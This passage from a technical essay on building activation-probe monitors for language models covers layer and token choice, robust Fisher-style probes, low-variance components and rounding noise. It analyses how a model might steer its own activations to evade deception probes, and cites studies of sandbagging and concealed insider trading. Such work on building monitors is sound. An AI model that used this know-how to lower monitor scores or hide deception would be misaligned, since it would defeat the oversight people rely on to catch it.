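The advice to read outside the controllable depths therefore suits properties that appear early, such as a dangerous topic. For deception, it at best supports a compromise, which is to read near the middle of the network. This compromise may not reduce performance much. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a comparison of 2,000 deception probes, the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of layer did.

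A deception monitor may not need to move to a different layer. The depth results concern concepts like bread, which a model can represent without acting on them. The deception probe that models failed to evade while deliberately underperforming worked at every layer the researchers checked, though they tried only two Qwen models and a few prompts. A builder should therefore measure how well a model can control its activations using the property the monitor is meant to detect.

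The two measurements together make it straightforward to choose a layer. Suppose a probe at layer 22 has a d′ of 3 and the model can lower the probe's score by one standard deviation, while a probe at layer 16 has a d′ of 2.5 and the model can lower that probe's score by 0.3 standard deviations. With normally distributed scores and a 1% false alarm rate, the layer 22 probe detects 75% of cases if the model does nothing and 37% if the model lowers the score as far as it can. The layer 16 probe detects 57% of cases if the model does nothing and 45% if it lowers the score. Choosing a layer this way does not help against free-text control, because different words produce different activations from the first layer on.

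### Which tokens to score

Control also varies between tokens. Averaged over 20 models, the effect of raising a concept was strongest on punctuation and determiners such as "the" and "a". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that a model needs its activations at a noun to copy that noun correctly, but can more easily represent something else at a comma. In Claude, Lindsey saw the concept spike on particular tokens with no obvious pattern.

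Punctuation and determiners may still be useful to a monitor that is meant to catch hiding, because when models tried to suppress a concept, the remaining trace was also strongest on those tokens. Another result from Gurnee and colleagues supports this. They trained a tool to describe Claude Haiku 4.5's activations in short phrases. At most tokens the phrases resembled the text to come, but at full stops and line breaks they were more often comments on the situation. For instance, at the indentation before one line of faulty code, the tool's description named the error that the code would cause.

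Models can't easily choose which kinds of token to affect. When Kowalski and colleagues asked models to represent a concept only on punctuation or only on adjectives, almost none concentrated it there. Models were better at targeting positions, especially the end of a sentence. This is a reason for caution about monitors that score only the last token of a model's reply, where the model may be best able to time a change in its activations. It matters less for a monitor that reads the end of a user's prompt, before the model has written anything.

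Reading only the last token can still give the best accuracy on ordinary examples. Boxo and colleagues did this because combining several positions made their probes worse, but that result may depend on how a monitor combines them. Suppose 5 tokens in a reply of 100 score 8 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.4, which might easily fall below a threshold set on harmless text. A monitor that takes the highest score over short stretches could give nearly 8 if the five tokens are adjacent. The model would have to lower every high-scoring stretch to evade that monitor. But a long harmless reply has more chances to produce one high score, so the threshold has to be higher.

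Wu and Wei compared a last-token probe at one layer with a probe that reads every token at every layer and takes the highest smoothed score. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the first has 3,584 weights and the second 100,352. The smaller probe needed fewer labelled examples to come close to its best performance, but the larger one overtook it when there were many. Wu and Wei didn't test either probe against a model trying to evade it. The larger probe reads the shallow layers, which a model controls poorly, but ordinary training doesn't favour those layers, and the probe may rely mostly on the deeper layers, which the model controls best.

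## Building a probe that gives less weight to controllable directions

After choosing a layer and tokens, the builder fits the monitor direction w. To make w rely less on directions that the model controls, the builder can remove those directions from the activations before fitting the probe, or keep them and reduce their weight. Either change reduces detection somewhat when the model isn't trying to evade the monitor. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much weaker the model's control is along the directions that remain.

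### Three meanings of "off-manifold"

Researchers use "off-manifold" to mean late principal components, what remains of the activations after removing the leading components, or internal states that no prompt can produce. Someone who follows advice to monitor "off-manifold" could build quite different monitors depending on which meaning they use.

A monitor that reads a late principal component, such as the 512th in Ji-An and colleagues' experiment, uses a single low-variance direction. If a builder instead removes the first 32 components from Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions, the probe can use any combination of the other 4,064, some of which may have substantial variance. In the earlier example with variances of 60, 30 and 10, removing the first component leaves 40% of the total variance.

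The third meaning comes from work on steering, in which an engineer adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt could produce. A model has a finite vocabulary and context window, so there are finitely many prompts, and their activations are separate points. Adding a vector to one point has essentially no chance of landing exactly on another. The proof covers random vectors and difference-of-means vectors. An engineer could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would then diverge at the next.

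They also tested three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Their search tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduced the recorded activation, then moved to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. When the researchers instead chose the token that came closest to the recorded activation at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt. A steered activation therefore tends to stay closer to its own prompt than to any other prompt of the same length.

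This meaning doesn't help a builder choose a direction, because the gaps between reachable points lie in every direction, including along the first principal component. A model can also evade a monitor with any score below the threshold, without reaching an exact state. Mishra and colleagues don't establish how close a prompt can come to a steered activation.

The result matters for testing because a tester who simulates evasion by adding vectors to the activations may be testing states that the model never reaches on its own. In one experiment, steering a model and showing it dozens of examples of answers to harmful requests both made it stop refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

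Some researchers also use "manifold" for a curved surface. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits such a surface to natural activations and finds that moving along it produces more natural outputs than moving in a straight line. A straight path can leave a curved surface while staying in the space of the leading principal components, and a probe restricted to late components would miss this.

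### A direction needs some variance to be useful

A monitor direction must respond to the property the monitor is meant to detect, and any response adds to the variance. Suppose a share p of the labelled examples have the property, and the two groups' average scores differ by g. The examples with the property average (1 − p)g above the overall mean, and the others average pg below it. The total variance of the scores is therefore

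total variance = variance within groups + p(1 − p)g²

Since the variance within groups can't be negative, the total variance is at least p(1 − p)g². For example, if two harmful cases score 3 and 5 and two harmless ones score 1 and 3, the gap is 2 and p is 0.5, so the gap contributes a variance of 1. The variance within each group is also 1, which makes the total 2. A direction with no variance on the labelled data must have a gap of zero, so a probe fitted to that data can't learn anything from that direction.

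Monitoring uncontrollable directions only works up to a point, because if nothing could change a model's activations along a direction, the property being monitored couldn't change them either.

The bound applies to the gap in raw units, so a low-variance direction can still have a high d′. The variance also depends on how common the property is. With a standard deviation of 1 within each group and a gap of 3, the total variance is 3.25 if half the examples have the property, but only about 1.01 if one in a thousand does, as may be the case in ordinary traffic. Someone who computes principal components on ordinary text could therefore find an excellent monitor direction among the late components, because few of the examples had the property.

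Small samples create a different problem. Activations on new text will vary along many dimensions that have no variance in the activations from Ji-An and colleagues' 600 sentences. Some of that variation may be useful, but a probe trained on those sentences can't learn to use it.

### Ordinary probes already use low-variance directions

A standard way to find the direction with the highest d′ is Fisher's linear discriminant:

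w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Σ is the covariance matrix within the groups, which describes how much the activations vary along each axis and how they vary together across axes. If the activations vary independently along each axis, the weight on an axis is the difference in averages along that axis divided by the variance along it.

For example, if one axis has a gap of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, and another has a gap of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, each has a d′ of 2. Fisher's method gives them weights of 0.2 and 20, so the low-variance axis gets 100 times the weight. The two axes still contribute equally to the score, because the gap and standard deviation along the second are 100 times smaller. Together they give a d′ of 2.83. The difference-of-means method uses the gaps as weights, 20 and 0.2, and its d′ stays at 2.00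 because the second axis has almost no effect on the score.

A difference-of-means probe barely uses an axis with a small raw gap between the groups, however well that axis separates them. Late principal components can have only small raw gaps, so this kind of probe barely uses them. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reports that difference-of-means probes did about as well on the first 64 principal components as on the full activations, and infers that later components are unlikely to add much signal. This comparison can't show whether a Fisher probe would have found signal in the later components.

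A probe may also put a large weight on an axis that carries no information about the property. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of brain data. The groups average +1.5 and −1.5 on channel 1 and zero on channel 2, and the covariance matrix is

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

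The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), so channel 2, where the groups don't differ, gets twice the weight of channel 1. The two channels share noise, so adding channel 2 cancels some of the noise in channel 1. This raises d′ from 2.97 with channel 1 alone to 4.63 with both.

Noise cancelling gives a model another way to lower the score. If the model could lower channel 2 by two of that channel's standard deviations, the combined probe's d′ would fall from 4.63 to 2.24, which is worse than using channel 1 alone, even though the property had not changed. A builder who tested only the model's control of channel 1 would miss this weakness.

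Haufe and colleagues call w a filter and distinguish it from the pattern, which describes how the signal shows up in the data. Multiplying w by the covariance matrix gives the pattern, up to a scale factor. In their example, this turns (1, 2) back into (1, 0), correctly showing that only channel 1 carries the signal. The difference-of-means method gives the pattern, while Fisher's method gives the filter. A monitor's score depends on the filter, so the builder has to measure control along the filter. A model that can move its activations a long way along the pattern might move the score less than expected, or it might move the score through an axis that doesn't appear in the pattern.

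### Why builders add a penalty

If Fisher's method already makes good use of low-variance directions, it may seem that a builder only has to remove the penalty on large weights that most probes include. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show why this can go wrong. They studied probes that predict a number by least squares, with a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the quantity the fit minimises. Along each principal component, the weight is

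weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. With yes-or-no labels, an unpenalised least-squares probe points in the same direction as Fisher's, so the formula is informative about classifiers too, although most monitors use logistic regression, which the analysis doesn't cover.

With a finite sample, even a component that has nothing to do with the target will have a small covariance with it by chance. Without a penalty, the resulting weight is about

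σ(target) / (σ(component) × √n)

where σ is a standard deviation. With 8,000 examples and a target standard deviation of 1, this gives a weight of about 0.001 on a component with a standard deviation of 10 and about 1 on a component with a standard deviation of 0.01. A probe with thousands of low-variance components to draw on can therefore end up pointing mostly at noise.

The researchers trained probes on Llama-2-7B to predict 8,000 people's birth years from the model's activations at the end of each name. For 3,976 of the 4,096 components, the covariance with birth year was within the range expected by chance. Without a penalty, the probe's average squared error was 0.05 on its training examples and 0.38 on new ones, on a scale where guessing the average gives 1. With a penalty of λ = 10,000, the errors were 0.27 and 0.28.

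That penalty adds 1.25 to every variance in the formula. A component with a variance of 0.01 then gets a weight 126 times smaller, while the weight on the top component, with a variance of 25,570, hardly changes. The variance along the probe direction rose from 0.02 to 3.8. The penalty, which is the usual remedy for overfitting, therefore moves a probe away from low-variance directions, where Ji-An and colleagues found the least control. With more labelled examples, chance covariances shrink and a builder can use a smaller penalty.

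Emneby and colleagues also tested whether the model used the directions their probes had found. They replaced one person's value along each direction with another person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved towards the second person's. The swap had almost no effect with the unpenalised probe's direction, but with the penalised probe's direction it removed about half of the error measured without a swap.

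The swaps show that the model's answer doesn't depend on the unpenalised direction, but they don't show whether the model could move its activations along it. An instruction earlier in the prompt can still change the activations along a direction that has no effect on later layers. Moving them along such a direction also wouldn't make the model's answers worse.

A second experiment, on a small transformer trained on sequences built from three symbols, shows that low-variance directions can hold information. The unpenalised probe's error on new sequences was about a tenth of the penalised probe's, but swapping values along its directions again had almost no effect. When the researchers fitted the unpenalised probe on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, more than 90% of its squared weight went to a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸.

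Nobody could read such a component in a deployed language model. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Khatri found that changing the batch size in this format typically moved the activations by about 1% of their length. This noise tends to be smaller along components with lower variance, but that trend describes only the order of the components, so the noise could still shrink more slowly than the signal. A builder can check whether the noise hides the signal by running the same texts at two batch sizes and comparing the difference in scores with the gap between the groups.

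### Dropping directions or penalising them

To drop the first k principal components, a builder removes them from each activation vector before training:

h′ = h − (v₁ · h)v₁ − … − (vₖ · h)vₖ

Here v₁ to vₖ are the components to remove, each with length 1. The builder then fits the probe to h′. Because w is perpendicular to all the removed components, the model can't change the score by moving its activations along them. The same formula works for other directions once the builder makes them perpendicular to one another.

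Dropping the controllable directions is easy because it needs only a ranking and a cut-off. But it discards a direction that the model controls only slightly better than the cut-off, however well that direction separates the groups. The probe then can't use that direction to cancel noise either. In the two-channel example, dropping channel 2 reduces the separation by more than a third, even though channel 2 carries no signal.

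Penalising keeps every direction but takes account of what the model could do with it. The builder looks for the w that maximises

(w · Δμ − worst-case shift) / √(wᵀΣw)

The first term, w · Δμ, is the gap between the groups' average scores. The worst-case shift is the most the model can lower the score in harmful cases, and the denominator is the standard deviation of scores within a group. The whole expression is the d′ that remains after the worst-case shift.

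Researchers in electrical engineering solved this problem for a different purpose. Kim, Magnani and Boyd, in *Robust Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, wanted a classifier that would hold up when small samples left the groups' averages uncertain. They maximised the separation under the worst averages consistent with the data, and showed that this takes two steps. The first is to find the possible gap that would make the groups hardest to separate. The second is to apply Fisher's formula to that gap. It makes no difference to the mathematics whether the averages move because of sampling error or because a model moves them. If z is the shift that leaves the least separation, the solution is

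w = Σ⁻¹(Δμ − z)

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives the same formula for an adversary that can alter each input within a fixed limit. The paper assumes that both groups are normally distributed with equal covariance, and it lets the adversary shift both. A model evading a monitor only has to shift the harmful group, so here z is the limit on that shift.

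The formula is simpler if the axes are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the model can move activations along each axis up to a separate limit. The weight on each axis is then its separation minus the model's control over it, or zero if the control is larger. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) describes this as soft-thresholding the mean. If the model's control exceeds the separation on every axis, all the weights are zero, and no choice of w will detect a model that uses its full control to evade detection.

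### An example with three axes

The following numbers are illustrative. Three independent axes each have a standard deviation of 1. Axis 1 separates the groups best, but the model also controls it best:

| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Furthest the model can lower the activation | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Fisher's weights are 2, 1 and 1. The gap between the groups' average scores is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 6, and the standard deviation of the score is √(2² + 1² + 1²) = 2.45, so d′ is 6 / 2.45 = 2.45. The model can lower the score by 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 3.4. This reduces the gap to 2.6 and d′ to 1.06.

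Dropping axis 1 gives weights of 0, 1 and 1. Penalising gives weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which are the separations minus the control. Detection rates are for bell-shaped scores and 1% false alarms:

| Probe | d′ | d′ under control | Detected | Detected under control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 2.45 | 1.06 | 55% | 10% |
| Axis 1 dropped | 1.41 | 1.13 | 18% | 12% |
| Penalised | 2.09 | 1.24 | 41% | 14% |

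The penalised probe does better than the probe without axis 1 in both situations. The model can cancel three quarters of the separation on axis 1, but the remaining quarter is still useful, and the axis also helps when the model does not steer its activations.

The gain over Fisher's probe is small, however. The penalised probe detects about 4 percentage points more when the model lowers the score as far as it can, but about 14 points fewer when the model doesn't try to lower it. It therefore catches more harmful cases than Fisher's probe only if the model uses its full control in about 80% or more of them. For the probe without axis 1, that threshold is about 97%. A builder who mainly fears a model that always tries to evade might accept this trade-off, but Fisher's probe would usually be the better choice for detecting misuse by users.

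The result changes if the model can lower its activations by 0.5 on every axis:

| Probe | d′ | d′ under control | Detected | Detected under control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 2.45 | 1.63 | 55% | 24% |
| Axis 1 dropped | 1.41 | 0.71 | 18% | 5% |
| Penalised | 2.41 | 1.66 | 53% | 25% |

Dropping axis 1 now makes the probe much worse, because it removes the strongest signal and leaves axes that the model controls just as well. The penalised weights are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the penalty slightly favours axis 1, and the penalised probe performs almost the same as Fisher's.

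### When low variance helps

In these examples, control is in standard deviations, so the variance of an axis doesn't affect the results by itself. It matters only if it tells the builder something about control. The following table shows how far a model could move its activations along three directions, in standard deviations, under different assumptions:

| How far the model can move its activations | SD of 10 | SD of 1 | SD of 0.1 |
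|---|---|---|---|
| The same distance (0.5) along each direction | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| In proportion to the natural spread (5, 0.5 and 0.05) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A distance that falls faster than the spread (5, 0.2 and 0.005) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Low variance protects a monitor only in the last row. It makes no difference in the middle row, and in the first row the low-variance direction is by far the easiest to defeat. Ji-An and colleagues' measurements fit the last row, because the control effect fell for later components even after they divided by the standard deviation. They used one kind of experiment with prompts, so a builder would need to confirm the result for the model and property being monitored.

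The formula for the best probe leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the model has a limited total amount of movement to divide among the directions, and a matrix C describes how far it can go along each. Putting this limit into Dan and colleagues' formula gives

w = (Σ + κC)⁻¹Δμ

where κ is a number that grows with the model's overall control. If the model can move the same distance in every direction, C adds the same constant to every variance. That is exactly the effect of a ridge penalty, so the ordinary penalised probe, which favours high-variance directions, is the right defence against such a model. If the model's control is proportional to the natural spread, C is a multiple of Σ and the best direction is still Fisher's. The best probe shifts weight towards low-variance directions only if control falls faster than the spread.

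Dobriban and colleagues prove a related result for two groups of equal size whose activations vary equally in all directions. If an adversary can shift activations equally far in all directions, the best ordinary classifier is also the most robust one. They find an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and robustness when the groups differ in size, but it concerns overall error, where the threshold depends on how common each group is, whereas a monitor with a fixed false-alarm rate sets its threshold from harmless cases alone.

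How the signal is spread across directions also matters. Dan and colleagues compare two problems that are equally easy without an adversary. In one, the whole difference between the groups lies on a single axis, and in the other it is spread evenly over all the axes. With 4,096 axes and a total separation of 12 standard deviations, the evenly spread signal is about 0.19 standard deviations per axis. An adversary that can move each group by about 0.09 on every axis closes that gap, so no classifier does better than guessing. When the signal is on a single axis, the same adversary reduces the separation only from 12 to 11.8.

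If a builder drops the leading components and trains a probe to combine weak signals from thousands of late ones, shifts too small to notice on any one component could add up to a large change in the probe's score.

### Estimating what the model can do

Builders can't measure control separately along thousands of components. The effects also might not combine as they do in the three-axis example, which assumes the model can push every axis to its limit at once. If moving one axis restricts the others, as happened with the monkeys' neural activity, the penalty is too strong and makes the probe worse at ordinary detection with no benefit in return.

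Kim and colleagues' method doesn't require separate limits for each axis. It accepts any convex set of possible gaps, meaning a set that includes every mixture of its members. A builder could therefore work with whole activation vectors:

1. Run the control tests on cases that have the property, and save the activations as well as the scores.
2. For each prompt that asks the model to lower the reading, subtract the average activation without the request from the average with it. Reverse the sign, so that each vector shows how much of Δμ the model can remove.
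3. Treat zero, these vectors and all mixtures of them as the shifts available to the model.
4. Find the shift z that leaves the least separation, and calculate w from it.

This needs an estimate of Σ, and the estimate has no inverse if there are fewer labelled examples than dimensions. Kim and colleagues also allow for uncertainty in the covariances, which in their solution adds a constant to each variance. The probe therefore has a ridge penalty as well as the control penalty, and the two can have opposite effects on the weight given to low-variance directions. The ridge penalty reduces it because the data there are unreliable, while the control penalty may increase it because the model can't move its activations along those directions.

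A simpler approach is to train several probes with penalties of different strengths and measure how well the model can control each one. Emneby and colleagues chose their penalty similarly. They fitted about a dozen probes to predict the target, then picked the one whose direction had the most accurate effect when they swapped values. Someone building a monitor would instead pick the probe with the highest detection rate after the model has tried to lower its score.

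Whichever method the builder uses, the shifts come from prompts written to lower an earlier score. The model may be able to change the score along a new w through shifts that those prompts never produced, so the finished probe needs its own control test with new prompts. If the new prompts produce a larger shift, the builder can add its vector to the set and refit the probe.

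## What the restriction costs in detection accuracy

If most of the evidence for a property lies along the leading principal components, a probe that avoids them will miss many true cases even when the model is not trying to hide them. Experimental results conflict on this, partly because properties and models differ, and partly because many experiments tested only one side of the question.

### Which components transfer to new kinds of deception

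Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the components that let a deception probe work on scenarios unlike its training data (out-of-distribution, or OOD). They trained logistic regression probes on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 231 role-play replies in which the model had a chance to lie, and tested the probes on three other datasets. In two, the model acts as a trader and may hide its use of insider information, either in a report or when asked directly. In the third, the model deliberately underperforms on some tasks (sandbagging).

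The researchers computed principal components from the role-play replies and kept the first 100. For each new dataset, a search started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved the probe's AUROC on that dataset. The search used the new dataset's labels to choose components, but the probe's weights always came from the role-play data. It stopped after 8 to 15 components on average.

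This method needs labels from the new dataset, which someone building a monitor often won't have. So the researchers also asked GPT-5-mini to describe each component based on the replies that scored highest and lowest on it, and to rate how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They kept the 19 components with the highest rating.

| Probe | Insider trading report (AUROC) | Sandbagging (AUROC) |
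|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the new dataset, first 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Choosing by description closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the search on the report dataset, and 25% on sandbagging. On the direct question, the full probe reached 0.874, which left little to gain. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the three role-play probes would catch only about 6%, 26% and 40% of deceptive reports at a 1% false alarm rate.

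The ranks of the chosen components decide whether this result counts against low-variance probes:

| Components | Range of ranks | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 with the most weight in the role-play probe | 1–41 | 8 |
| Chosen by search, insider trading report | 6–97 | 62 |
| Chosen by search, direct question | 28–86 | 71 |
| Chosen by search, sandbagging | 9–86 | 46 |

The role-play probe relied mostly on the first dozen components, which were largely the wrong ones for the new datasets. A probe on the leading components, using as many as the search had chosen, also did much worse on the report and sandbagging datasets. This is good evidence against relying on the leading components alone, but it doesn't show that low variance helps, because random draws from 100 components would have a median rank of about 50, close to that of the components the search chose. The search never chose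 any of the first five components, but random draws of the same sizes would also miss all five about 15% of the time.

Yoo and Skapars left out components beyond the 100th because later components matched interpretable features less well, and 231 examples can yield at most 230 components anyway. Most of the chosen components rank between 32 and 100, a range where Ji-An and colleagues' estimate leaves it unclear whether a model has control. The two studies computed their ranks from different texts, so the ranks aren't strictly comparable.

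Another reason for caution is that a model choosing its own words could probably change components 62 and 86 by writing differently, whatever their variance. The search chose each of these components for two datasets. GPT-5-mini described component 62 as separating denial and deflection from giving details, and component 86 as separating hedged, defensive wording from plainer replies.

### Keeping the leading components or removing them

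Several studies have trained probes on the leading components alone and lost little accuracy. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the best accuracy for each property changed by at most 5 percentage points between 4 and 64 components. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) used probes to recover the probabilities that Qwen3-1.7B needed to predict sequences. Performance levelled off at about 64 to 128 components, and harder sequences needed more.

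These results show that the leading components contain enough information for detection, but the remaining components might too. To measure how much accuracy a low-variance probe would lose, a researcher has to remove the leading components and retrain the probe on the rest.

*Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings* (2024) tested how removing components from three language models' embeddings affects classifiers that tell human writing from machine writing. Removing the quarter of the components with the highest variance lowered accuracy for all three models, while removing components with low or average variance did not. In some tests, accuracy stayed well above chance even with the top 90% removed, so the low-variance components held some usable information, though less than the others.

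*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) removed components of BERT, an older language model, starting with the smallest. Accuracy fell from 80% to 75% with about 55% of the components removed, to 70% with about 85% removed, and to 63% with 97% removed. Guessing gives 50%, so much of the accuracy above chance came from the few largest components, but the others also contributed.

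For some properties, removing the top components barely lowers detection accuracy. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, trained probes to identify which of ten languages a text was in. In some layers of the Qwen3 models, two components accounted for 98% of the variance. Probes on those two did no better than guessing, while probes on the remaining components reached 96–99% accuracy. The result held across a wide band of layers in Qwen3, BLOOM-7.1B and SmolLM3-3B.

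It also shows that a cut-off based on a share of variance can remove very different numbers of directions in different models. At the layers tested, removing 98% of the variance would remove two directions in Qwen3-8B but 3,477 in OPT-6.7B. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found that models also differ in which directions affect their output. In the final layer of GPT-2, the eight directions of highest variance affected the output less than random directions did. In the final layer of Pythia and Qwen models, the high-variance directions were roughly the same as the ones that mattered for the output.

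Boxo and colleagues removed the probe's own direction instead of principal components. They trained a deception probe, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this until accuracy reached chance. That took about 20 rounds in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. If a model can easily control one deception direction, a builder may therefore have many others to try, although later ones are less accurate. Boxo and colleagues didn't measure how much the activations varied along the later directions or whether a model could control them.

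Results from image recognition suggest that how much accuracy the restriction loses depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) studied a network trained to sort pictures into ten classes. A classifier using only the first 9 components was right 94.1% of the time, the same as with all 512, while one using components 10 to 512 was right 20.5% of the time. However, these later components helped to detect images unlike any in the training set. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) likewise found that the components needed to detect abnormal images were those that varied little across normal ones. A monitor for rare misbehaviour is in some ways more like an anomaly detector than a ten-way classifier, since the behaviour contributes little to the variance of ordinary traffic.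 Nobody has shown that the finding applies to deception in language models.

### What else the leading components carry

The leading components reflect whatever varies most in the sample, which may be unrelated to the property. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) showed this by adding either "banana" or "shed" to prompts that contained film reviews. The activations then grouped mainly by the added word and only weakly by whether the review was positive. Methods that find a prominent direction without labels found the one that separated the two words, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%.

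A similar problem can arise without a planted word. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared prompts designed to change six properties, such as whether the model thought it was being evaluated. In Qwen3-235B, the first component accounted for 96.1% of the variation among the average changes in activation. The researchers interpret this component as a general sign that someone had modified the prompt. Training probes with labels instead produced six nearly perpendicular directions. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the top component at one layer mainly changed the format of the model's answer.

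But sometimes the property being detected is what varies most. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) took the differences between the activations for paired statements and classified using one component of those differences at a time. On a dataset about cities, the first component was right 99% of the time when the researchers read the activations at the answer. When they read them at the full stop, the first component was right 51% of the time and the second 97%.

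*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a probe's truth direction held between 0.5% and 29% of the variance across nine tasks, with an average of 7.5%. An average direction in a 4,096-dimensional space would hold about 0.02%, so none was a low-variance direction. The shares would probably be smaller in ordinary text, where true and false statements don't alternate by design.

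*Fresh in memory* (2025) gives an example of a weaker signal. Linear probes could distinguish facts a model learned in an earlier stage of fine-tuning from facts it learned later, even though the two groups overlapped completely along the first two principal components. The researchers conclude that the signal lies in low-variance directions, but it could also lie along the third or tenth component, since the first ten together held less than 30% of the variance.

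### Whitening the activations

A builder can whiten the activations instead of removing leading components. Whitening rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) shows that the difference-of-means method on whitened activations is the same as Fisher's method. Whitening also stops a penalty on large weights from favouring high-variance directions.

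Reducing the influence of leading components goes back at least to *All-but-the-Top* (2017), which improved text classification by removing them from word vectors. For newer models, however, *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) found that the effect of whitening depended on the model and the task, and advises against it for classification.

*Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) gives one reason whitening can fail. When a sample has fewer examples than dimensions, whitening places all the training examples at the same distance from one another. Two similar lies are then as far apart as a lie and a recipe, so the classifier can't learn from similarities among the training examples. It can still compare new examples with the training examples, so it keeps some ability to generalise. A deception probe trained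 on 231 replies in 4,096 dimensions would have this problem unless its builder limited how much whitening stretched the smallest components.

### Labelled examples

Leaving out the leading components makes a probe need more labelled data, because it has to combine many weak signals. Suppose a builder has n labelled examples, half with the property, and knows how widely activations vary within each group. If the activations have a standard deviation of 1 along each of k independent directions, the estimated gap between the groups has an error variance of 4/n in each direction. A difference-of-means probe then achieves a separation of about

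δ² / √(δ² + 4k/n)

where δ is the separation it would have with unlimited data. For δ = 3, detection at 1% false alarms would be:

| Directions the probe combines | 400 examples | 4,000 examples | 40,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 74% | 75% | 75% |
| 100 | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| 4,064 (all but 32 of 4,096) | 15% | 57% | 73% |

A penalty on large weights reduces this problem for a probe on the full activations, but a builder who removes the leading components needs another way to narrow the choice of direction. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes the builder knows the spread of the activations, though the builder can estimate most of that spread from unlabelled text.

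In experiments, probes can need even more data. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to find tokens that a model predicted worse than its confidence suggested. In a Qwen 2.5 model with 896 dimensions, the probes found almost nothing with fewer than 450 tokens per dimension. The signal reached its normal strength above 600 tokens per dimension, or about 540,000 in total. Repeated runs agreed closely even below this threshold, so narrow error bars were not evidence that the probes had enough data.

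Labels in that experiment took no extra work to produce because they came from the model's own errors. Labelled examples of deception are harder to produce, but large collections now exist. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, released 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether the model had said something it believed to be false. Training probes on more of these transcripts improved the detection of hidden side tasks in three models. The probes combined information from many layers and tokens, and the study didn't test low-variance directions separately.

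### Rounding noise

A gap along a low-variance direction may be so small that rounding hides it. Khatri measured the effects of rounding most thoroughly, across three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, three batch sizes, three number formats and four depths. Khatri trained 768 probes on one configuration and tested them on the others, at the last token of the prompt and at the 5th, 10th and 20th tokens the model generated.

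Changing the configuration changed 0.076% of verdicts at the prompt. It changed 2.8% at the 20th generated token, mostly where the wording had also changed. The detection rate at 1% false alarms changed by at most 0.34 percentage points. When the models used 32-bit numbers and only the batch size differed, none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

These probes could use any direction, so the low rates don't show how well a probe limited to late components would perform. Khatri also compared noise with variance only for the first 50 components, so nobody knows whether the noise keeps shrinking with the signal through the 512th.

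Suppose activations have a length of 100, and rounding moves them by 1% of that, spread evenly over 4,096 directions. The noise in each direction then has a standard deviation of about 0.016. If a direction has a d′ of 3 and activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 along it, this noise lowers detection at 1% false alarms from 75% to 74%. If the standard deviation is 0.01 instead, d′ falls to 1.6 and detection to 24%. Switching from bfloat16 to float16, which reduced the noise about eightfold in Khatri's tests, would restore detection to 73%. But float16 can't represent very large activations, and one of the three models produced invalid values in it.

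### Unfamiliar text

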